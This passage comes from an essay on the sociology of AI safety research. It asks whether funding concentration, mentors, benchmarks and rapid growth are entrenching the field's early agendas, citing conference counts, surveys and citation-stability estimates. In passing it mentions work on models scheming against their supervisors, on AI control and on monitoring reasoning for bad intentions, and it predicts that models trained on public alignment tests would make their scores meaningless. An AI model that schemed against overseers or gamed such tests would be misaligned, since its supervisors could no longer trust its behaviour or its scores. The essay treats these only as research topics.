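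These changes are only a rough measure of turnover. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry in 2025 and redrew their categories, so some agendas may have disappeared only because they merged with others.

Older problems have also outlasted the methods people first tried on them. On the website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, Arb Research sorts agendas by which problems on a 2023 list they might help to solve. It lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under the difficulty of keeping a capable system open to correction. Both concerns go back at least to MIRI's agenda. The conference data also include 164 papers on scalable oversight, one of the five concrete problems of 2016. These problems may have lasted because early researchers chose well, or because later researchers have not looked for better ways to divide up the subject.

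### Funders, companies and mentors

Philanthropic funding appears highly concentrated. Among the safety papers at the three conferences, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, are credited in 10 and 8. These figures count acknowledgements rather than money, and Arb Research does not total the public funding figures. Its survey also received money from Coefficient Giving.

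However, those 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of the total. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available, or 16 per cent, had such a link. Most of the growth at conferences has therefore come from researchers outside the field's traditional institutions.

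Under ETO's broad definition, no institution comes close to dominating. In ETO's *AI safety* data for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University ranks first with 646 articles, about 1 per cent of the total implied by the country figures. American output grew by 66 per cent over the period and Chinese output by 365 per cent.

Established organisations may have more influence than their share of papers suggests, because they train many of the people who later lead projects. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received about twenty times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. It was the leading organisation on 48 of the conference papers, more than any other. If a few dozen mentors choose each new group's projects, newcomers may learn the same agendas even if they never read the same famous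 papers.

### What Chu and Evans's estimates imply

Chu and Evans's results allow a rough projection of the effect of growth. In their headline figures, a tenfold increase in a field's yearly papers is associated with a rise of about 0.25 in the rank correlation of its fifty most-cited papers. The rise is about 0.09 after controlling for subject and year.

| Growth in yearly papers | Rise, headline figures | Rise, allowing for subject and year |
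|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fourfold, as in ETO's data for 2018–2023 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 20% a year for five years | 0.10 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the correlation would rise from 0.25 to 0.50 or 0.34. If the same fifty papers stayed on the list, a paper that had moved about 18 places a year would move about 14 or 17. The smaller estimate is the better guide because the headline figures also include the effect of time passing. By that estimate, growth alone would do little to stabilize the ranking of AI safety's leading papers, and chance may account for part of that small effect.

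However, the two estimates may not apply to AI safety. Chu and Evans studied subjects in Web of Science, which mainly indexes journal articles, whereas much of the discussion in AI safety takes place in forum posts, preprints and company reports. According to Arb Research, much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in the long documents that accompany its models. Forum posts tend to link to other posts without formal references, so a canonical post could be almost absent from a citation database.

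The mechanism may also differ in AI safety. Chu and Evans's account depends on the choices of many separate readers, but a major AI safety funder or company could redirect many researchers at once by announcing what it will fund or by reorganising a team. Such decisions could sustain an agenda long after most researchers have lost interest, or end it within months, however many papers the field publishes.

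It is also unclear which field's size matters. Safety researchers have to follow machine learning too, which produces tens of thousands of papers a year. If the limit is how much researchers can read, they may already have been overloaded when safety was a tiny field, and more safety papers would add little to their reading.

Finally, at the rate in ETO's data, AI safety research output grows tenfold in about eight years, whereas science as a whole takes about forty. Chu and Evans's figures come mostly from subjects that had decades to split into specialities and start new journals as they grew.

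### Reasons to expect the early agendas to harden

The field's institutions are a stronger reason than its size to expect its early agendas to harden. With very few foundations to apply to, applicants have a reason to describe their projects in terms those foundations already use. Foundation staff may be open to new ideas, but they can only fund what people propose. Studies of biomedicine suggest that funding rules affect how far scientists explore and that eminent researchers can deter newcomers. Both effects could be stronger in a field with few funders and shared mentors.

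Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems, are another possible cause. A paper that improves a score on a known test is easy to write, review and compare with others. Each such paper also cites the one that introduced the test, making it more prominent. Roytburg and Miller note that safety researchers often use benchmarks and red-teaming as stand-ins for the values they care about, and that critics call some of this "safetywashing". Researchers could keep focusing on a poor test for years simply because everyone else reports results on it.

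Conferences may favour established topics too. AI control, which tries to get useful work from AI systems even if they are working against their supervisors, had 22 outputs in Arb Research's survey for 2025 but accounts for only nine of the conference papers from all eight years. Some of the gap must come from the time new work takes to reach conferences, and some from different definitions. But if the gap persists, newcomers who learn about the field from conferences will mostly see its older topics.

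Automated research could have a larger effect than any of these. Arb Research lists several projects that aim to have AI systems do safety research, and an earlier comparison in twelve fields found that research software proposed ideas closer to existing work than people did. Suppose people write 1,000 safety papers a year, of which 100 open a new line of research, and AI systems add 9,000, of which 90 do. The number of new lines rises from 100 to 190, but their share of all papers falls from 10 per cent to 1.9 per cent, which would make them much harder for researchers to find.

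### Reasons to expect the field to keep changing

The strongest evidence against the field becoming fixed on its early agendas is that it has already changed direction several times. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes a turn from alignment, which means giving AI systems the right goals, towards control. It also notes that MIRI, which wrote the agent foundations agenda, had become a policy organisation. That agenda is hardly entrenched, since its own authors have moved on to other work.

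New AI systems also bring problems that nobody could have studied earlier. When models began to write out long chains of reasoning, researchers could try to detect bad intentions by reading that reasoning. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind in September 2024, and the 2025 survey lists 17 outputs on monitoring such reasoning. The canon of machine learning changed within about a decade, and safety researchers had to follow because they study systems that other people build.

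These changes can also make benchmarks obsolete. The 2024 survey predicts that developers will train models on public alignment tests and that the scores will soon mean little as a result. If the field has to keep replacing its tests, it can't easily settle on one.

Researchers have sometimes moved away from a popular method after poor results. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had performed poorly on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. That year's survey still lists 44 outputs on this family of methods, more than for any other agenda except red-teaming. Other groups evidently kept working on these methods. They may have had good reasons to continue, or they may have started before the negative result appeared.

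Newcomers could help by bringing methods from other subjects. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point to control theory, reliability engineering and computer security, which have long traditions of making complex systems safe. According to Transformer, safety research is also becoming more common in ordinary computer science departments, where people do not depend on the same mentors and funders.

Growth might even reduce the danger of the field settling on an agenda too early. In simulations of scientific communities by Zollman and by Rosenstock and her colleagues, communities were most likely to agree too early when they were small, closely connected and short of data. AI safety research fit that description better in 2016 than it does today.

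Some of this novelty may be superficial, however. Researchers who test whether models scheme against their supervisors are studying behaviour that the 2019 paper on learned optimization described in theory. They may no longer cite it, because the idea has become common knowledge. The paper would then fall in citation rankings even as research on its agenda flourished.

### Whether the field needs more agreement

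The discussion so far assumes that a fixed canon would be bad for AI safety, but Kuhn's account of mature science suggests that a field without shared foundations makes little progress. There are signs that AI safety lacks such foundations. The 2024 survey mentions a proposal by Grietzer and Jha to give up the word "alignment" because it covers six different aims, ranging from preventing AI systems from taking over to making sure that they solve problems as specified. Two teams could therefore both report progress on alignment while working on different questions.

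Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics to become one coherent discipline. They propose joint conferences and shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to make it misbehave and treats different groups fairly. They say two disputes stand in the way. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about human extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system.

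Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh favour pluralism. They argue that defining safety by the risk of human extinction excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and leads people who doubt that risk to resist sensible precautions.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because researchers can agree on tests and definitions without agreeing on which approach will work. Shared definitions would let them compare rival approaches and notice when one fails. Agreement on an approach is harder to justify now. In Kuhn's account, scientists unite around problems that somebody has solved, and AI safety's early agendas consist mostly of open problems.

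People who expect very powerful AI soon may still prefer to concentrate on a few approaches, since spreading a thousand researchers over 70 agendas leaves about 14 for each. The argument depends on knowing which approaches to keep, and a short deadline leaves less time to correct a wrong choice.

### How to measure entrenchment in AI safety

Most of the data for a direct test already exist. The authors of *How much of ML research is about AI safety* have published their classification of every conference paper, and Arb Research has released the roughly 3,300 links from which it compiled its survey. A study could proceed as follows:

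1. Combine conference papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, and count a link from one post to another as a citation.
2. Rank the most-cited works for each year since 2019, using both a narrow and a broad definition of the field.
3. Measure how much each ranking changes from one year to the next, after randomly discarding citations so that every year has the same number.
4. Check whether papers that cite the early agendas use their ideas or only mention them in the introduction.
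5. Compare the rankings with old versions of course reading lists and with funders' calls for proposals.

The last two steps would help distinguish a canon that guides research from one that people cite out of habit. Funders' calls for proposals could also show whether changes in what researchers cite come before or after changes in what funders support.

The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, which allows a further test. Chu and Evans would expect researchers who had published on safety before 2023 to cite the leading papers more after the surge than before. If these researchers cited the leading papers less, either growth did not have the effect that Chu and Evans describe or something else outweighed it.

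ChatGPT's release in late 2022 complicates the test because it changed what the field studies just before the surge. Older papers about other kinds of AI system may have lost citations because they had become less relevant. Comparing topics that language models changed a great deal with topics they changed less, such as the mathematical theory of agents, would help separate this effect from the effect of growth. The test is also limited because few researchers had published before 2023. It could detect a large change in what they cite, but probably not one as small as Chu and Evans's lower estimate.
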